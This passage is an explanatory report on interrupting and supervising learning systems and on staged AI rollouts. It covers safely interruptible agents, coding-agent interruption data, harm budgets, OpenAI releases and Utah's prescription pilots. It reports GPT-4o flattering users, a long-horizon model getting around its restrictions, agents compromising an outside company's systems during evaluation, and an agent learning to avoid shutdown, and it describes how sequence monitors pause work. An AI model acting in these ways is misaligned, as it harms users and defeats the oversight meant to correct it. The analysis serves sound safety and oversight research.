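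The AI used about 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the larger saving was at the mixed-use building. The AI stayed within the limits on results about as often as the old rules did. The old rules were a fairly demanding comparison because the engineers had tuned them before the trial.

Like interrupted switchback blocks, hand-backs could still bias the comparison if the analyst sorts hours by which controller was running instead of which one was scheduled. Matching on temperature and demand would not correct for a hand-back caused by a broken sensor. This is a realistic worry because Luo and colleagues found some of their data faults only when they noticed that the AI had lost control.

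Luo and colleagues report neither the number of hand-backs nor a confidence interval for the savings, so it is hard to judge how much hand-backs or chance could have affected the result. One trial also paused for part of August, which may have raised the AI's average savings because it saved less energy in hot weather.

The AI also changed during the trial. It retrained every day, while the researchers fixed software and relaxed limits that turned out to be too strict. Savings grew over time, but Luo and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was learning, the software fixes or cooler weather. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* therefore treats the work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

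### When the AI learns from being interrupted

If an AI keeps learning during a trial, an interruption can change its later behaviour as well as the experimenter's data. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then the owner has to switch the robot off and carry it in to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. These interruptions reduce the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, which its owner did not intend.

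#### Two update rules

Whether the robot learns this depends on its algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the robot receives a reward r and reaches a new situation, s′. It then updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × target

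Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The two methods differ only in the target:

Q-learning target: r + γ × the highest Q of any action in s′

Sarsa target: r + γ × the Q of the action actually taken in s′

The factor γ gives less weight to later rewards. For simplicity, γ is 1 in this example and each trip is a separate task. Going outside earns no reward in itself. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0.

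Q-learning uses the higher of these two values, so its target for going outside is 1 even if someone then forces the robot to shut down. Sarsa uses the value of the action that followed, so its target is 1 on dry trips and 0 on wet ones, and its estimate settles around 0.5. Since sorting boxes is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays inside.

This works only if the software records the shutdown as an action the operator forced on the robot. If it instead recorded that the robot tried to carry a box and earned nothing, Q-learning would also come to value the trip at 0.5.

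Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change removes the bias from Sarsa. When someone interrupts the robot, "Safe Sarsa" calculates its target from an action that the robot's own policy might have chosen, instead of the one the operator imposed.

#### The conditions of the theorem

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa eventually learn to act as well as they would if nobody were ever going to interrupt them again. The proof requires the following:

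- The number of situations is finite, and the AI can get from any one to any other.
- Rewards stay within fixed bounds.
- For each action in each situation, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. The updates therefore shrink, but not so fast that learning stops early.
- The AI's own policy gradually stops exploring, but the AI still tries every action in every situation infinitely often, despite the interruptions.
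- An attempt to interrupt the AI sometimes fails, with the probability of success rising towards 1 over time.

The last condition is needed because a robot that was always shut down in the rain could never learn what carrying a box in the rain is worth. One schedule that satisfies the theorem makes the stop button work with probability 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the button would fail 14% of the time after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the AI fewer chances to learn. The refund desk faced a similar trade-off when it blocked some overrides at random, but few operators would accept that trade-off for an emergency stop.

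The theorem also describes what happens in the limit, so it gives no guarantee for a three-month trial. A cooling plant produces only about 300 observations a day. The cooling AI had some practical protection because it learned only from energy use in the 15 minutes after each action, so a hand-back could distort only what it learned from the last few actions before it.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all algorithms can easily be made safe in this way. They mention policy search, which adjusts the AI's behaviour directly instead of choosing actions from a table of estimated values. The question matters because much of the reinforcement learning now used on language models is of this type.

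Orseau and Armstrong note that removing interrupted episodes from the training data is not a reliable solution either. If staff stop the refund chats that are going badly, the remaining chats will rarely show how a bad one ends. An AI trained on them would overestimate how well refund chats go, as would an analyst who counts only completed runs.

### Fixing the learner and its fallbacks in advance

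Engineers may also want to step in when a learning system breaks down. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with a planned response to such failures. Its app, Oralytics, works with an electric toothbrush that records how well people brush. Twice a day, an algorithm decides whether to send a prompt encouraging the person to brush well. The algorithm learns from all participants' data and updates once a week.

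The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the work, requires researchers to register clinical trials in advance. Trella and colleagues argue that if a team changes its algorithm during a trial, other scientists can't tell exactly what the team tested or repeat the result. Before the trial, they therefore fixed the rules the algorithm would use to update its estimates as data came in.

To prepare, the team drew on an earlier study that had tracked 32 people's brushing for 28 days, according to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022). Nobody in that study received prompts, so its data showed how people normally brushed but not how they would respond to a message. The team then ran a pilot with ten people in spring 2023 and started the main trial that autumn, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical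 Trials* (2024).

The main trial enrolled 79 people for 70 days each. An automated monitoring system detected faults and applied one of three fallbacks, all of which the trial needed:

| Fault | Fallback | Use during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| The app can't get a new schedule of prompts | Keep using the last schedule it received | Two outages of two days each, affecting 23 and 24 people |
| The system can't create a schedule | Decide each prompt with a 50% chance | Three failures, affecting one, one and five people |
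| Data are missing or malformed | Store what arrives, but do not learn from it | Eight days, with one person affected each day |

The first fallback was possible because each morning the system created a schedule for the next 70 days, instead of deciding only that day's prompts. The second keeps the data useful for estimating a prompt's effect, because a prompt sent with a known 50% chance is still randomly assigned. If an engineer had chosen who got prompts during a failure, the analyst would have had to guess why.

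The fallbacks did not cover a separate engineering fault that caused seven people's data to be saved incorrectly, so Trella and colleagues could analyse data from only 72 people.

They also checked whether the algorithm had learned anything real. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that situation. They then compared the algorithm's estimates with those from the actual trial. The algorithm had apparently learned that prompts helped in the evening if a person had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. In a similar morning situation with more prompts, its estimates also suggested a benefit, but the simulations produced the same pattern by chance. As at Waymo, these conclusions depend on how well the simulation matches real behaviour.

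Oralytics had an easier task than many deployed systems because a badly timed message about toothbrushing does little harm. A random fallback would be much harder to justify for an AI that adjusts drug doses.

### How often do people interrupt coding agents?

Coding agents, which write and run software with some independence, now provide large-scale data on interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and counts interruptions per turn. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question or when a user stops it.

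People who had used Claude Code about ten times interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Yet people who had reached 750 sessions let it act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions.

Anthropic attributes this to users changing how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user who checks every action can reject a bad one before it starts, so she has less need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in if something goes wrong. The interruption rate can therefore rise even if the agent doesn't make mistakes more often. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks.

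#### Why these are not error rates

Many interruptions have little to do with errors. Anthropic used its AI model Claude to classify 500,000 of them, and the most common reasons were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
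| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Even the first category includes both the agent's mistakes and information the user forgot to give. The last three categories, which make up 19% of interruptions, may occur when the agent is working perfectly.

The interruption rate also leaves out errors that nobody notices in time. If an agent makes a mistake in 10% of turns, an attentive user might catch half of the mistakes while the agent is running and interrupt another 4% of turns for unrelated reasons, for an interruption rate of 9%. A less attentive user who catches only a tenth of the mistakes, and also interrupts another 4% of turns for unrelated reasons, would have a rate of 5%. The agent is equally unreliable for both users, but its interruption rate is lower with the one who misses more mistakes.

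Making people approve every step might not reveal the missing errors. The programmer Simon Willison argues that people tire of constant confirmation requests, and that asking them to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely.

Turn length can also affect how often users interrupt. Half of the turns in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a problem, while the very longest last more than 45 minutes. If agents work for longer at a time, users could interrupt a larger share of turns simply because each turn gives them more opportunities. Agents can lower that share by stopping to ask questions, which can settle a problem before the user needs to intervene. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

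Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The evidence that results improved comes from the success rate, not from the drop in interventions. The success rate also has a weakness, since Claude judged whether each task had succeeded.

A firm could estimate the agent's actual error rate by having reviewers check random samples of both interrupted and uninterrupted turns. Suppose users interrupt 9% of turns, and reviewers find agent errors in a third of the interrupted turns they check and in 5% of the uninterrupted ones. The overall error rate is then about 7.6%, and more than half of the errors are in turns that nobody interrupted.

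## How large may each stage be, and who may stop the rollout?

Supervisors miss some of an AI's errors, so the size of each stage limits how much harm the AI can do before anyone notices. Many firms choose stage sizes by rough guidelines. Li and colleagues developed an algorithm that calculates the sizes from a limit on total harm. It is designed to reach an even split between the old and new versions as quickly as the limit allows, because an even split gives an experiment the most statistical power.

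### From a harm budget to a stage size

The refund desk would first set two numbers. The harm budget, B, is how many more harms the shop will accept over the whole rollout than if staff handled every request. The tolerance, δ, is the highest probability of exceeding B that the shop will accept. Suppose B is 150 wrongful refusals and δ is 5%.

The shop then divides the tolerance among the stages. If each of T stages has a probability Δ of breaking the budget, the probability of getting through all of them is (1 − Δ)^T. Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives:

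Δ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T)

With a tolerance of 5% and five stages, each stage gets about 1.02%.

After each stage, the shop estimates how much of the budget the AI has used. It can't count the extra harms directly, because nobody knows how staff would have handled the AI's requests, so it uses the comparison group's rate of harm. Suppose the AI handled 1,000 requests in the first stage, with 110 harms, while staff handled 9,000, with 900 harms. At the staff's rate of 10%, the AI's requests would have led to about 100 harms, so the AI has used about 10 of the 150 extra harms in the budget.

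The true figure could be quite different, since 1,000 requests is a small sample. The algorithm represents this uncertainty as a posterior distribution, which combines the shop's beliefs before the rollout with the data so far. If the shop had no strong beliefs, the posterior depends almost entirely on the data. The AI's true harm rate is then probably within two percentage points of 11%, and the staff's within 0.6 points of 10%.

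The last step is to find the largest number of requests the AI can take in the next stage without the risk of breaking the budget rising above 1.02%. With a normal distribution, the condition is:

expected total of extra harms + 2.32 × standard deviation ≤ 150

Both terms grow with the size of the stage. If the AI handles 3,400 requests, the expected total is 44 harms, made up of the 10 already counted against the budget and 34 from the new requests, at one per hundred. The standard deviation is about 45, so the left side comes to 149, and 3,400 is close to the maximum. Most of the budget is a reserve in case the AI causes more harm than expected. If no number of requests meets the condition, the stage does not go ahead.

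### What the shop can decide along the way

The shop must keep B and δ fixed, but just before each stage it can choose the number of stages, each stage's share of the tolerance, and how much of the budget to hold back for later. The stage tolerances must not add up to more than δ, and the shop may not plan to spend more than B in any stage.

Holding back some of the budget helps if the shop expects to fix faults during the rollout. Li and colleagues simulated a feature that began harmful and improved with each stage. Saving budget or tolerance for the later stages led to a faster rollout, because more remained once the feature had become useful. They also applied the algorithm to a six-stage release at LinkedIn, simulating individual users because the real data were private. With some budget held back, the algorithm produced roughly the schedule that LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen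 without a formal budget.

A manager can pause the rollout at any time without breaking the guarantee, since a stage in which the AI handles no requests adds no harm. She can't safely make a stage larger than the algorithm allows. The guarantee covers only the amount of harm, so if she keeps checking the results and stops after a bad week, she also needs a test of the AI's effect that remains valid whenever she stops.

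The budget counts net harm, so an AI that prevents 200 wrongful refusals but wrongly refuses 200 other customers uses none of it, although the second group might reasonably object. Li and colleagues offer a more general version that lets the user define harm, for example as the worst effect across several measures. This version requires more computation and generally produces smaller stages.

In simulations with ten stages and a tolerance of 5%, the algorithm exceeded the budget in only about 1.2% of runs, even when the outcomes did not follow a normal distribution. It failed when the new version became more harmful from stage to stage, because it predicts the next stage from the previous ones and so kept underestimating the harm.

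### When reviewers cannot keep up

Li and colleagues assume full compliance, so their algorithm doesn't account for overrides. This may not matter if staff override the same share of the same kinds of cases at every stage. The shop could then treat the AI and its supervisors as one system, and count the difference between the groups as assigned against the budget. But as the rollout grows, the same number of staff will have to supervise many more cases.

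In an invented example, an AI causes 10 extra harms per 1,000 cases if nobody reviews its work. Review removes 80% of these harms, and staff can review 500 cases a day.

| Cases per day | Share reviewed | Extra harms per 1,000 cases | Extra harms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 6.0 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 25% | 8.0 | 16 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 9.2 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 9.6 | 96 |

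If the first stage has 1,000 cases a day, the shop will measure 6 extra harms per 1,000 and predict 60 a day at ten times the size, but the actual number will be 96. A budget of 600 extra harms that was expected to last ten days would run out in just over six.

The AI's effect has worsened from stage to stage even though the AI has not changed, which is the situation where the algorithm failed in simulation. The example also violates the assumption that cases do not affect each other, because every case assigned to the AI makes staff less likely to review the others.

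The shop can predict the problem if it chooses cases for review at random and records reviewed and unreviewed cases separately. In the first stage, it would then find 2 extra harms per 1,000 reviewed cases and 10 per 1,000 unreviewed ones. With 5% of cases reviewed, the weighted average is 9.6 extra harms per 1,000. If staff working alone cause harm in 10% of cases, the shop needs nearly 15,000 unreviewed cases, and as many in the comparison group, for an 80% chance of detecting the extra 10 per 1,000. At 500 unreviewed cases a day, collecting them takes about a month.

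Staff would prevent more harm by reviewing the cases that look most dangerous, but then the reviewed and unreviewed cases would not be comparable. A simpler precaution is to tie the size of each stage to the number of reviewers. In this example, a shop that accepts at most 6 extra harms per 1,000 can give the AI at most twice as many cases as staff can review.

### Four real rollouts

OpenAI and the state of Utah have published accounts of four staged releases. None describes a harm budget of this kind, but readers can check them for three things an experimenter would want: a comparison group, a gate (a condition set in advance for moving to the next stage) and a recorded reason for any decision to stop.

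| Release | Comparison group | Gate set in advance | Recorded reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | In a small A/B test before launch | For some safety risks, but not for sycophancy | Yes, without a measurable threshold |
| Long-horizon model, 2026 | None described | None described | Yes, without a measurable threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Only in laboratory tests against an older model | Yes, for dangerous capability | Yes |
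| Utah prescription renewals, 2026 | None described | Yes, but accounts differ | The state refused to stop and explained why |

#### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

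OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes conflicting evidence before the launch of a model update. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to choose which evidence to act on, and it launched the update.

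The A/B test had a comparison group but measured the wrong outcome. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. People often like being flattered, so these measures could favor a flattering model. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, so the test partly measured what training had already rewarded. A larger test with the same measures would probably have led to the same wrong conclusion, with greater statistical confidence.

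Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was OpenAI's decision to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. OpenAI has since promised to block launches on qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good. This seems sensible, but one correct warning doesn't show how reliable the testers are. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and if the testers had felt uneasy about all of them, their unease would have done little to help OpenAI choose which to stop. OpenAI could check their reliability by recording their verdicts before every launch and comparing them with what happened, though this wouldn't show whether the launches they blocked would have gone badly.

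The fast rollout also limited what OpenAI could learn, because once everyone had the update, no users remained on the old version for comparison. A slower release would have exposed fewer people and kept a comparison group for longer, but it would have helped only if OpenAI had also started measuring sycophancy.

#### A model that OpenAI paused and brought back

OpenAI stopped another release much earlier, after giving some of its own staff access to a model designed to work for long periods without help. The model sometimes got around its restrictions in ways that tests before deployment had not revealed. In one case, each step looked acceptable but the sequence did not. OpenAI paused access, trained the model further and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. The monitor can pause the model's work and prompt the user to check it, and the user may then let it continue.

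Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI's July 2026 account, reports without giving numbers that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all low in severity.

As with Waymo's simulations, such a test is less informative if engineers have already used the same incidents to improve the system. OpenAI used observed failures to build new tests and safeguards, so if it then replayed some of those failures, the results may overstate how well the safeguards would catch new ones. The model could also behave differently in a replay, so an uneventful replay does not prove that a safeguard worked.

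OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the first few weeks after restoring access. This is more reassuring the more people used the model, but OpenAI does not report usage. For example, after 300 sessions without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

OpenAI recorded why it paused the model but described no threshold for pausing or restoring it. The company argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That is a good reason to allow pauses for unforeseen problems, but a weaker reason to leave the conditions for return open, because by then OpenAI knew which failures it had to prevent.

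#### Staged access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had defined a gate for GPT-6 Astra in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach it either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra was the first model the company judged to have crossed this threshold, so it needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

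The threshold determines when OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards, but not whether they are strong enough for release. For release, OpenAI requires that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company itself decides whether they do.

OpenAI also stopped parts of Astra's development after other OpenAI agents compromised an outside company's systems during an evaluation. It paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. The reason for the pause and the general condition for restarting are both on record.

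According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI then widened access in steps, starting with organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI initially reserved the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers.

These steps limit who can misuse the model, but they don't create comparable groups. Organisations that OpenAI trusts with early access presumably differ from its ordinary customers in skill and in what they ask the model to do. The comparisons OpenAI published come from laboratory tests. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, Sol tried to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task in 56% of trials, and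 Astra never did. Both results are encouraging, but the second test ran in a simulated environment without production safeguards, so it doesn't measure how often either model would do this in ordinary use.

OpenAI could have learned more by choosing at random which of several equally trusted organisations got access first. This would have shown how much Astra helps defenders and how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work. It would have been much less useful for measuring catastrophic misuse, which should be too rare to appear in a comparison of a few dozen organisations.

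The automatic monitor on Astra would complicate such an experiment. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For customers who use the model through their own software, the task stops. The same alert can therefore lead to a finished task for one customer and a missing outcome for another. OpenAI also expected to recalibrate the safeguards after launch, so early and late users may receive slightly different treatments.

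### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began testing an AI from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions. The pilot began with a plan to reduce human review. The AI may not handle controlled substances, start a new treatment or change an existing one.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) divides its prescription renewal pilot into three phases. In phase one, a physician must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the prescription goes out first and a physician reviews it soon afterwards. In phase three, physicians check only a random sample. The pilot moves to the next phase after showing "consistent safety". The letter gives no number for this standard.

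Accounts of Utah's AI prescription pilot differ on how many cases each phase requires. Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, describes the first phase as 250 patients and the second as the next 1,000. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians must review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article from the law firm Dinsmore, gives the same threshold and adds that physicians would then review a sample of about 10% of prescriptions. If the pilot covered 20 classes of drug, full review would end after 250 patients under the first version and after 5,000 prescriptions under the second.

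#### How much can 250 cases show?

According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a similar pilot in Utah, run by the company Legion, can advance only if physicians agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

The first gate therefore allows at most four disagreements. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% should fail, but it would pass about 13% of the time. One with a true rate of 98.5% should pass, but it would fail about a third of the time. The gate is still better than none, and the stricter one that follows should catch some of the AIs that wrongly pass. But 250 cases are too few to learn much about rare harms. Even if none of them led to a serious injury, the true rate of serious injury could be as high as 1.2%.

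Doctronic's results after five months would not have met Legion's standard. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest too cautious. Overall, they agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases.

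Some of these disagreements do little harm, since an unnecessary referral only takes up a physician's time and delays the patient. The 9% matter more for the later phases. If the AI performed the same way on 1,000 requests in phase three, it would renew about 65 prescriptions for which a physician would have wanted more information. A 10% sample would include only six or seven of them.

The agreement rate also has weaknesses as a measure of safety. Physicians judged the renewals using information the AI had gathered, and knowing its recommendation may have influenced them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and that the physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. Having some physicians assess patients without seeing the AI's recommendation would show how much it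 affects physicians' judgement.

The AI may also change between phases. The state would eventually like the AI to make fewer unnecessary referrals, though it says it is in no hurry. A less cautious AI would be a different system from the one physicians checked in phase one. According to TechTarget, the health policy scholar Michelle Mello is concerned that companies may be able to make large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

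#### Who can stop the pilot?

Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician to review any renewal, and in phase one the physician can override an individual case by refusing to approve it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either the state's AI office or the company stop the whole pilot by ending the agreement, at any time and for any reason.

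A company with this right could leave just before unfavourable results appeared. The agreement provides some protection by requiring monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the AI, and a final report within 30 days of the end date that covers harms and complaints. The AI office can also amend the safety plan in writing during the pilot. It has already agreed with Doctronic to collect core safety data first and leave economic and public health outcomes for later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, found no serious safety incidents. It also found no robust evidence of benefits, because those outcomes had been left for later.

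Others have much less power to stop the rollout. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for an immediate suspension, but the board is only advisory and the state refused, saying that a physician still reviewed every renewal. That answer is fair in phase one, but it won't apply once prescriptions go out before anyone has checked them. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

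*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state's AI experiment had grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI as well as Doctronic, and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

None of the published plans describes a comparison group, but the state could create one when a pilot enters phase two. It could randomly keep half of the renewals under the old rule, which requires a physician to approve each one in advance. Comparing the two groups' health would show how much harm the advance review had been preventing. One pilot might be too small to detect the difference. With 500 patients in each group and problems in 5% of cases under full review, the rate would have to almost double for an 80% chance of detecting it. The state could improve those odds by running the same comparison in several pilots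 and pooling the results.

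## How does adaptive management learn from actions it does not fully control?

Adaptive management is a way of managing a natural resource, such as a fishery, forest or river, while learning how it responds. Managers treat their decisions as tests, monitor the results and use them to choose the next action. They rarely control these tests completely. For example, a wildlife agency can shorten the hunting season, but hunters decide how many ducks they shoot. The operator of a staged AI deployment is in a similar position, because it decides how many cases the AI should get and its staff then override some of them.

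Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, describes the method as "implementing policies as experiments". The ecologist C. S. Holling named it in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). Holling and Sundstrom (2015), in *Adaptive Management, a Personal History*, recall that the word "adaptive" came to him after he read about survivors of the Managua earthquake, who got little help from official services and relied on their extended families. He wanted policies that would partly deliver results and partly serve as experiments. His colleague Carl Walters developed the technical methods in a 1986 book. In *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* (1990), Walters and Holling described management as a partner of science, designing "probes" that produce both understanding and an economic return.

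The US Department of the Interior, which manages about a fifth of the country's land, has published two guides to the method, both titled *Adaptive Management* (Williams, Szaro and Shapiro, 2009; Williams and Brown, 2012). Agencies have applied the method to forests, fisheries and rivers, including the Colorado below Glen Canyon Dam.

### The set-up and the cycle

Adaptive management begins with a set-up phase, in which managers and the people affected (stakeholders) agree on the problem and on measurable objectives. They list the actions they could take, build models to predict the effects of each, and plan how to monitor the results. At the refund desk, the objective might be to minimise wrongful refusals within a fixed budget, and the possible actions might be to give the AI 5%, 20% or 50% of requests.

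The stakeholders can disagree about how the system works. If the developer thinks the AI is safe and the staff doubt it, each view becomes a model with its own prediction. Williams and Brown advise choosing models and actions together, because a test can't distinguish between models that all predict the same result, and the manager's choice hardly matters if every action leads to the same result.

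Managers then enter the iterative phase, in which they choose an action, monitor what happens, compare it with each model's prediction and choose again.

### Updating the weights of two models

Suppose the shop has two models of its AI. Model A predicts harm in 4% of cases and model B predicts 8%. The shop has no reason to prefer either, so it gives each a weight of 0.5. In the first stage, the AI handles 200 cases and 10 end in harm.

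The probability of exactly 10 harms in 200 cases is 0.101 if A is right and 0.032 if B is right. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to the result, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

new weight of A = (0.5 × 0.101) / (0.5 × 0.101 + 0.5 × 0.032) = 0.76

The shop starts the next stage with this weight. If that stage also has 10 harms in 200 cases, A's weight rises to 0.91.

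The weights only compare the models on the list. If 30 of the 200 cases had ended in harm, B's weight would be almost 1, although B predicted only about 16 harms. Both models would be wrong, and collecting more data would not add a better one to the list.

Managers therefore need a slower loop in which they revise the set-up, including the models, the objectives and the choice of stakeholders. Williams and Brown call this institutional or "double-loop" learning. They warn that managers who revise the set-up as often as they change their actions may confuse the effects of the two. If the shop redefined "harm" every time it gave the AI more requests, it couldn't tell whether the new definition or the extra requests had changed the harm rate.

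### Trial and error, and the price of learning

A shop that withdraws its AI after one bad week is using trial and error. It has no prediction to compare with the result, so it can't tell whether the week was unusual. Even if model A is right, a stage of 200 cases will have 11 or more harms about 18% of the time.

In passive adaptive management, managers choose whatever looks best at the moment and learn from the results as a by-product, while in the active form they may accept a worse result now to learn faster. The two forms differ in degree. *Passive and active adaptive management* (Williams, 2011) compares their objectives, costs and likely rates of learning, using the example of lowering water levels on a wildlife refuge.

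Learning about the AI can be well worth some extra harm in the short term. Suppose a desk has excellent staff who cause harm in only 5% of requests. With equal weights on the two models, the AI's expected harm rate is 6%. Under passive management, the desk would leave every request with staff and never learn more about the AI. Under active management, it might give the AI 200 requests, which would be expected to cause two more harms than leaving them with staff, and adopt the AI if no more than 10 end in harm. With 10 harms, model A's weight is 0.76 and the AI's expected harm rate falls just below 5%.

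Using this test, the shop will wrongly reject the AI 18% of the time if A is right, and wrongly adopt it 7% of the time if B is right. But if the shop expects another 10,000 requests, the test prevents almost 30 harms on average, after allowing for those mistakes and the harms added by running the test.

Testing is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. If staff caused harm in 10% of requests, the AI would be the better choice under both models, and the shop wouldn't need to know which model was right. Williams and colleagues advise against an adaptive approach when information has so little value.

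A common form of active adaptive management applies different actions to different sites at the same time. Williams and colleagues note that randomisation, replication and control groups speed up learning. A staged AI deployment with a randomly assigned comparison group already has much of this design, though its operators seldom write down competing models of the actions' effects beforehand.

### The gap between the chosen action and the real one

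The Interior guides distinguish four kinds of uncertainty, all of which also occur at the refund desk:

| Uncertainty | In duck hunting | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental variation | Rain changes the number of ponds where ducks breed | Returns surge after Christmas |
| Partial observability | Surveys count only some of the ducks | The shop hears about only some wrongful refusals |
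| Partial controllability | Hunters shoot more or fewer ducks than the rules were meant to allow | Staff override some of the AI's cases |
| Structural uncertainty | Biologists disagree about how hunting affects survival | Nobody knows whether the AI's harm rate is 4% or 8% |

Adaptive management aims mainly to reduce structural uncertainty, and the other three kinds of uncertainty make that harder. One of them is partial controllability, which Williams (2011), in *Adaptive management of natural resources*, defines as the difference between the actions that decision makers target and those actually implemented. Overrides create this kind of difference. Williams and Brown also use the term for the gap between intended and actual results. The narrower definition is more useful for an AI deployment, because results can disappoint even if staff carry out the plan perfectly, and the organization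 needs to know whether the plan wasn't followed or didn't work.

The problem has been familiar since the field's early years. In 1986, Walters complained that resource scientists gave only token attention to social and economic forces "never completely controlled by management activities", as quoted in a textbook chapter by Rueter.

Williams and Brown describe two forms of partial controllability. In the first, a manager acts indirectly, such as by issuing hunting permits, and the effect is imprecise. In the second, an unforeseen event, such as a loss of funds, restricts or prevents an action after the manager has chosen it. Case overrides resemble the first form, because the shop sets the AI's share of requests but staff determine how many it ends up handling. Rollout overrides resemble the second form.

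#### Correcting the predictions

To account for imprecise control, each model should predict the results of what people will probably do, rather than of the plan. Suppose staff override 30% of the 200 cases, chosen at random, and cause harm in 10% of the cases they take over. The predictions become:

Model A: 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 10% = 5.8%

Model B: 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 10% = 8.6%

The probability of 10 harms is now 0.114 under A and 0.019 under B, so A's weight is 0.86. A shop that ignored the overrides would have calculated 0.76.

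That mistake is fairly harmless, but ignoring overrides can also lead the shop to favor the wrong model. Suppose A is right and staff override 40% of cases at random. The overall harm rate will be about 6.4%, which is closer to B's original prediction of 8% than to A's 4%. After 1,000 cases with 64 harms, a shop that ignored the overrides would give B a weight of 0.99, and more data would push that weight higher. If the shop used the corrected predictions, it would give A a weight of 0.98.

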